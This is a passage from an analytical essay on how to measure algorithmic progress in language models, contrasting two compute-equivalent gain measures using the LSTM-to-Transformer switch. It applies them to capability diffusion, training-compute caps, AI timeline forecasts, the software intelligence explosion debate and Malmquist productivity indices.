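A decisive experiment for language models would fix the methods used at two dates and train models with each set of methods across several orders of magnitude of compute. The old methods would need larger compute budgets than the new ones so that the two sets of models overlap in performance.

The switch from LSTMs to Transformers is a good first case because the competing predictions are far apart. The table uses the fits of Gundlach and colleagues. The parallel case gives the LSTM the Transformer's exponent from 10^17 FLOP onwards:

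| Transformer to match (FLOP) | LSTM compute if the curves are parallel | LSTM compute if the fits hold | Chip-hours if the fits hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1.4 × 10^19 | 9.1 × 10^19 | 63 |
| 10^19 | 1.4 × 10^20 | 2.2 × 10^21 | 1,500 |
| 10^20 | 1.4 × 10^21 | 5.4 × 10^22 | 37,500 |

The last column assumes a chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second. LSTMs would take longer because they process tokens in sequence, and each row covers only one successful run. Even so, a small research group could do the run in the first row. The last row would take less than a tenth of the GPU-hours that Khatri and colleagues used, not counting slower LSTM training or tuning.

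A smaller training run could be enough to distinguish between the predictions. At 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP, an LSTM should reach a loss of about 3.73 if the curves are parallel and 3.97 if the fits hold. This run would take about ten chip-hours at the same speed. If the LSTM reached 3.73, the case for a steeper Transformer curve would be much weaker. A loss of 3.97 would be harder to interpret, because poor tuning could also cause it.

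Tuning is therefore a bigger obstacle than cost in this first case. Experimenters could give the old and new methods the same number of trial runs at each scale, and repeat some of the search for good settings at the largest scale instead of relying on settings from small models. They would also have to decide whether the old methods may use later knowledge, such as the Chinchilla rule. Training the old methods once with the settings of their time and once with the best settings now known would show how much this decision matters.

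The experimenters should also predict R before they measure it. They could fit a curve to the old methods' smaller runs, calculate the compute those methods would need to match the new model, and then train a model with the old methods and that much compute. If it fell short of the new model, the extrapolation would have underestimated R.

A full comparison of two dates would also include the training text, as Patel and Han's did. Loss per token isn't comparable between recipes that use different tokenisers, so the experimenters would need to measure loss per character or byte. They would also need test text from several sources, because a model does better on text that resembles its training text. Benchmarks should cover several kinds of task and include questions that weak models can sometimes answer. R and S may differ between tests, so they should be measured separately for each one.

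Old datasets may also be too small. With 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained with 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP needs about 22 billion tokens, or about two and a half passes over the 9 billion in OpenWebText. At 10^22 FLOP it would need about 20 passes, and R would then mostly reflect a shortage of text. Developers in 2019 could have collected more web pages by the same method, so experimenters should also train a model with the old recipe on a dataset enlarged in that way. The difference between the two values of R would show how much of the gap comes from the size of the dataset.

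## Which measure answers which forecasting question

Until someone runs such an experiment, forecasters must use estimates that either measure S or assume that R and S are equal. Whether this matters depends on the question. We can use S to forecast when more developers will be able to afford an existing capability, but we need R to convert future training runs into the compute of a base year. We can't use either to forecast how fast AI would improve if training budgets stopped growing, because that depends on methods nobody has found yet.

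### Who can afford an existing capability

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of better algorithms and cheaper chips. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach, and the performance effect is that the same spending achieves higher performance. They adapted both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to the amount of training data.

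In the model, hardware turns a developer's spending into computing operations, and algorithms turn those operations into performance. One example of the access effect is the cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, which fell about 200-fold, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The price performance of AI chips doubled roughly every two years, which explains only about a fourfold drop. The rest came from better algorithms and anything else that cut the cost, such as fuller use of the chips.

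S is the algorithmic part of the access effect. Suppose the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor s each year, and a dollar buys h times as many operations each year. A developer who can afford only 1/k of the original training run then has to wait

years = ln k / ln(s × h)

If hardware improves 1.3-fold a year, a developer with a thousandth of the original budget can match the original result after about 5.1 years if new methods cut the compute needed 3-fold a year, or about 2.7 years if they cut it 10-fold a year.

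Using R here can give badly wrong results. In the example where developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers and then only enlarge their training runs, R reaches 22,000 after ten years. An analyst who divided the old LSTM's 10^18 FLOP by that number would conclude that 4.5 × 10^13 FLOP is now enough to match it. According to the same fits, matching it still takes 3.9 × 10^16 FLOP, the same as on the day of the switch.

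Pilz and colleagues imagine three kinds of developer: the largest spenders, companies with substantial budgets that don't try to lead the field, and individuals or academic groups. As efficiency improves, each group in turn becomes able to train a model with a given new capability. By the time individuals can do it, the largest spenders are far ahead, because the same improvements also raised the performance of their models. Dangerous capabilities should therefore appear first in the models of a few large developers and spread later, leaving time to prepare defences.

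S determines the length of that interval. How far ahead the leaders stay depends on the gap between the curves at high performance. If the gap widens with scale, the leaders gain more from a discovery than their followers do. If a task has a ceiling, as recognising handwritten digits does, the leaders stop gaining and the followers catch up. Pilz and colleagues drew their curves only to illustrate the two effects and made no claim about the slopes, so we can't tell from their model which case is more common.

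An estimate of S also applies to followers only if they know the new methods. OpenAI published the architecture and training details of GPT-2 but almost none for GPT-4, so outsiders may save less compute than the leading developers could. But someone who downloads a released model needs no training compute, so S is irrelevant to them.

### How long a cap on training holds

Several proposals for governing AI would limit the size of training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more than 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips), or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Current training runs already exceed the cap; DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about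 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

A cap on compute is meant to limit capability, so Scher and colleagues need a rate for S. They use the rate of threefold a year from the 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues and conclude that the size at which inspectors have to watch a chip cluster must also fall threefold a year, until even consumer computers could be dangerous. This is one of their reasons for restricting AI research as well, which they admit is normally a bad idea. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expresses the same rate in chips: a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 in 2024.

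Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, and a cap of 10^24 takes effect now. The table compares the threefold rate with Ho's best guess of tenfold:

| | Threefold a year | Tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a run at the cap reaches the capability | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Years until a run at the monitoring threshold (10^22) reaches it | 8.4 | 4.0 |
| Cap that would keep the original safety margin after three years (FLOP) | 3.7 × 10^22 | 10^21 |

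The limit of 16 chips may fail sooner. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 16 of them perform about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year. That would be enough to reach a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today after about 18 months of progress at the threefold rate, or about eight months at the tenfold rate.

An average rate also doesn't show sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues also worry about such jumps, and cite an estimate that the Transformer reduced the compute needed 7.2-fold, or nearly two years of progress at threefold a year. Gundlach and colleagues' fits give a saving of about 340-fold for an LSTM with 10^22 FLOP, or more than five years of progress. After another invention like that, a cap that had worked for years could fail within months.

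Forethought draws a more hopeful conclusion from scale dependence. If most past gains came from making training runs larger, the compute needed for a given capability should fall more slowly under a cap. The cap would then last longer, and there would be less need to restrict research.

This argument is stronger for new capabilities than for existing ones. Most direct measurements of S on recent models are well above threefold a year, and part of that saving probably comes from training on the outputs of stronger models. A cap would stop developers from training stronger teachers, but followers could keep learning from the existing ones until they reached the same level.

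Forethought also considers the opposite policy, in which governments let training runs grow but try to slow research. One proposal, AI 2040, would raise the largest runs from 10^26 FLOP now to 10^32 in 2035. Forethought expects such a policy to work poorly, because more compute makes a scale-dependent improvement easier to notice. If nobody had discovered the Transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by a margin researchers could hardly miss. This seems right for inventions like the Transformer, but it doesn't apply to improvements that save the same factor of compute at every scale.

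Regulators could avoid forecasting S by measuring it as they go. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests adjusting the threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than its predecessors. But the regulator would then learn of a saving only after somebody had used it. Pilz and colleagues point out a similar problem with a voluntary pause by the leading developers. As the pause goes on, more outsiders can afford to train the models the leaders have agreed not to build.

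### Forecasts in base-year compute

Some forecasters first estimate how much compute it would take to train a future AI system with the methods of a base year. They then multiply the physical compute available in each later year by an efficiency factor, or divide the requirement by that factor, and look for the year when developers have enough.

The efficiency factor should be the compute gap between base-year and later methods at the future system's performance. For the developer who first trains that system without wasting compute, this gap is R. S measures the gap at an older model's performance, so using it makes the forecast too late if the gap widens with performance and too early if the gap narrows.

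The best-known forecast of this type is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra estimated how much compute training TAI would take with 2020 algorithms, partly by comparison with the human brain, and lowered that requirement over time to allow for better algorithms. For the rate of decline, she drew on Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet measurement, which is S at a far lower level of performance.

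Hernandez and Brown had found that the required compute halved every 16 months, but Cotra assumed a halving time of two to three years. One reason, according to Ho's essay for Epoch AI, was that progress may be faster on tasks researchers can easily measure than on other tasks. Hernandez and Brown had argued for an adjustment in the opposite direction, because their measurement leaves out whatever first makes a capability possible. Both points are reasonable, but nobody has measured the size of either effect. Ho also cites a critic who thinks Cotra's original median date, around 2050, may have been over a decade too late because she underestimated software progress.

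A later forecast by Epoch AI defines effective compute as the physical compute that developers would need "if algorithms did not improve", which is R multiplied by the new model's compute. Its rate of algorithmic progress comes from Erdil and Besiroglu's study of image classifiers, which assumes that R and S are equal. To account for the difference between image classifiers and potentially transformative models, Epoch AI multiplies this rate by a factor taken from a poll of its own researchers. The median factor cuts the rate by about a third. Epoch AI also limits the total gain, because progress can't continue at the same rate forever.

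In that forecast, the efficiency factor depends on the year but not on the requirement, so it is the same whether transformative AI would take 10^27 or 10^35 FLOP with base-year methods. If newer methods have steeper curves, the factor should be much larger at 10^35 FLOP. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, also counts effective FLOP relative to a base year, 2025. It limits the total gain to 100,000-fold by default, but considers limits from 50-fold to 100-million-fold. That range allows for a lot of uncertainty about the limit, but a single factor still can't represent a gain that varies with scale.

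The LSTM fits show how large the error can be. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when developers will reach the loss that an LSTM would reach with 2.9 × 10^28 FLOP. Developers have just switched to Transformers, their largest run uses 10^18 FLOP, and their compute budgets will grow 4.1-fold a year. A Transformer reaches that loss with about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which developers will be able to use after ten years. But the forecaster has measured S, which is 26, and divides the LSTM's requirement by it to get 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, which developers won't be able to use for nearly 15 years.

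Distillation produces the opposite error. If the forecaster used DistilBERT's S of about 33, the forecast date would be two and a half years earlier, even though copying an existing model doesn't produce a more capable one.

Forecasters can reduce both errors by updating the base year. If they state the requirement in terms of today's methods, they no longer have to estimate what the methods of 2020 would have needed, and R has to cover only future improvements. They still have to extrapolate the scaling curve of today's methods to the performance of interest.

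### Progress while training compute stands still

Shortages of chips or electricity, or an effective cap, could stop training runs from growing. To forecast progress in that case, we need the gain from future algorithms at today's scale. We can define this gain as R, with today's methods as the old ones, a future year's methods as the new ones, and both models given the budget of today's largest runs.

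Past growth in R is a poor substitute because some of it came from larger budgets. If compute stayed constant for a decade, the LSTM example would show no gain, but a forecaster who extrapolated its past growth of 1.73-fold a year would predict a 240-fold gain.

This matters for the debate about a software intelligence explosion. In this scenario, AI systems take over AI research and find better methods, which make them better researchers, so progress accelerates without more chips. Most models of this scenario use a parameter, r, which Ho's essay for Epoch AI explains. Each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, progress keeps accelerating, and if it is below 1, the feedback loop dies out. Published estimates of r are very uncertain and lie on both sides of 1.

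Ho thinks these estimates contain two errors with opposite effects. They are based on software efficiency improving threefold a year, while his best guess is tenfold, which implies a higher r. He expects r to rise several-fold, but r is proportional to the logarithm of the yearly factor, so this change alone would only about double it. The estimates are also based on all progress coming from research effort, or from research effort and the compute used for experiments. If part of it came from training larger models with a few scale-dependent methods, the estimates overstate research's contribution, and r should be lower.

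The two corrections move r in opposite directions. Suppose, as an invented example, that an analyst assumes threefold progress a year and finds that r is 1.2. If growing budgets supplied 1.73-fold of that progress, research supplied the other 1.73-fold, so the corrected r is 0.6 and there is no explosion. If total progress was instead tenfold, deducting the same 1.73-fold for budgets leaves 5.8-fold for research, and r rises to about 1.9.

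However, the tenfold rate doesn't fit this use well. It is a guess about S, so it includes savings from copying stronger models, and the best AI system available has no stronger model to copy. This is a reason to give less weight to the correction that raises r.

Ho describes several ways AI systems doing research might get around the shortage of training compute. They might find methods with much steeper scaling curves, including some that look unpromising in small tests, or many improvements that help equally at every scale. They might also improve the data, for example by building better practice environments for reinforcement learning, which may depend less on scale. Ho suspects the first two are hard, since human researchers would otherwise have found such methods already, but he accepts that many very capable AI researchers might find them.

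He considers an explosion less likely than he did before he looked into the question, but still possible. He gives about a 15 percent chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year of automating AI research.

Limited compute could also make new methods harder to discover, because small tests can miss improvements that depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues point out. Ho quotes an OpenAI researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale.

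*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues 36 innovations, 9 of which took a negligible amount of compute to develop. For the others, the compute used in experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year. Researchers may have used more compute simply because they had more, as the paper suggests, so this growth doesn't prove that they needed it. It also doesn't follow from the nine innovations that needed little compute that progress would continue without the extra compute. Some innovations of this kind save time but not FLOP, so neither R nor S would count them.

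In an August 2026 note, Forethought argues that scale dependence could move a forecast for constant compute in either direction. The argument for a lower forecast is that past progress at a fixed amount of compute was slower than the usual estimates imply, and future progress may be too. The argument for a higher forecast is that each new level of compute makes new improvements possible. Past discoveries are then a weaker guide to how many remain, and there may be far more to find at 10^32 FLOP than at 10^27.

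The downward case has better evidence, though most of it comes from extrapolating one set of small experiments. The upward case is mainly a reason for wider uncertainty, and is most relevant to an explosion that begins after training runs have grown a lot. If compute stopped growing now, the important unknown would be how many useful methods remain to be found at the scale of today's largest runs. There could be many, since only a few companies have worked at that scale, and not for long, but nobody has a good way to count them.

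### Reporting the gain as a function of compute

An analyst who publishes one multiplier has chosen one of these questions on the reader's behalf, often without mentioning it. Publishing the whole compute-equivalent gain function avoids this. From the rounded fits of Gundlach and colleagues, the function for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers is approximately

f(C) = 2.4 × 10^(−4) × C^0.28

where C is the LSTM's compute. Someone who wants to know how cheaply a Transformer can match an LSTM with 10^18 FLOP inserts that number and gets about 26. Someone making a forecast in LSTM-equivalent compute can calculate R as f(C2)^1.39, where C2 is the Transformer's compute, and gets about 540 for a Transformer with 10^20 FLOP. The exponent of 0.28 also shows that the gain depends on scale, since a constant function would have an exponent of zero. Readers can then tell whether multipliers that rise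 from year to year come from new inventions or only from larger models.

The function takes more work to measure because it requires runs at several scales with both methods. An analyst who has only the published results of released models usually can't estimate it. A formula can also make an extrapolation look more certain than it is. The formula above comes from LSTM runs of less than 10^17 FLOP, so anyone who publishes such a function should state the range of compute the experiments covered.

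### The economists' average

Economists face a similar choice when they compare productivity in two periods, because they can use either the old or the new technology as the standard. *The Economic Theory of Index Numbers and the Measurement of Input, Output, and Productivity* (Caves, Christensen and Diewert, 1982) defined a Malmquist index for each case. *Productivity Growth, Technical Progress, and Efficiency Change in Industrialized Countries* (Färe, Grosskopf and colleagues, 1994) avoided the choice by taking the geometric mean of the two.

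The calculation is simple when compute is the only input. Divide the compute each model used by the least that the standard methods would need for the same performance. Then divide the old model's result by the new model's. If neither developer wasted compute and the old methods are the standard, the old model's result is 1 and the new model's is 1/R, so the index is R. With the new methods as the standard, the results are S and 1, so the index is S. The Malmquist index is therefore

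M = √(R × S)

Färe and colleagues compared outputs, but comparing inputs suits AI better because compute, unlike performance, has a natural unit.

The index can also separate waste from progress. Let W1 be the compute the old developer used, divided by the least that the old methods needed for that performance, and let W2 be the same ratio for the new developer and the new methods. With G for the gap between the curves, as before,

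M = (W1 / W2) × √(G(p1) × G(p2))

Färe and colleagues call the first factor efficiency change and the second technical change. In their study of 17 industrialised countries from 1979 to 1988, Japan's productivity grew fastest, and almost half of that growth came from efficiency change. All of the productivity growth in the United States came from technical change. Splitting S in the same way would help when an estimate starts from a wasteful model such as Grok 3, because the model's waste would no longer be mistaken for an improvement in methods. But analysts would need to know both scaling curves to calculate the split, and they rarely do.

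The average, M, is not the right measure for any of the forecasting questions. For an LSTM and a Transformer trained with 10^22 FLOP each, S is about 340 and R about 3,200, so M is about 1,000. That is three times too high for someone who wants to match the LSTM with less compute, and three times too low for a forecast in LSTM-equivalent compute. Two parallel curves with a constant gap of 1,000 would give the same M, so M doesn't show whether the gain depends on scale.

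M can also hide the direction of a change. If a data filter cut small developers' compute needs by a factor of four but made large developers use four times as much, S would be 4, R would be 0.25, and M would be 1, which indicates no change. When the old methods have a ceiling and R is infinite, M is infinite too, even if S shows no saving.

Even with averaging, multiplying the gains from successive periods may also not give the gain over the whole period. In the earlier invented example, with methods from 2016, 2020 and 2024, M is about 4.5 from 2016 to 2020 and 10 from 2020 to 2024. The product is 45, but comparing 2016 directly with 2024 gives about 63.
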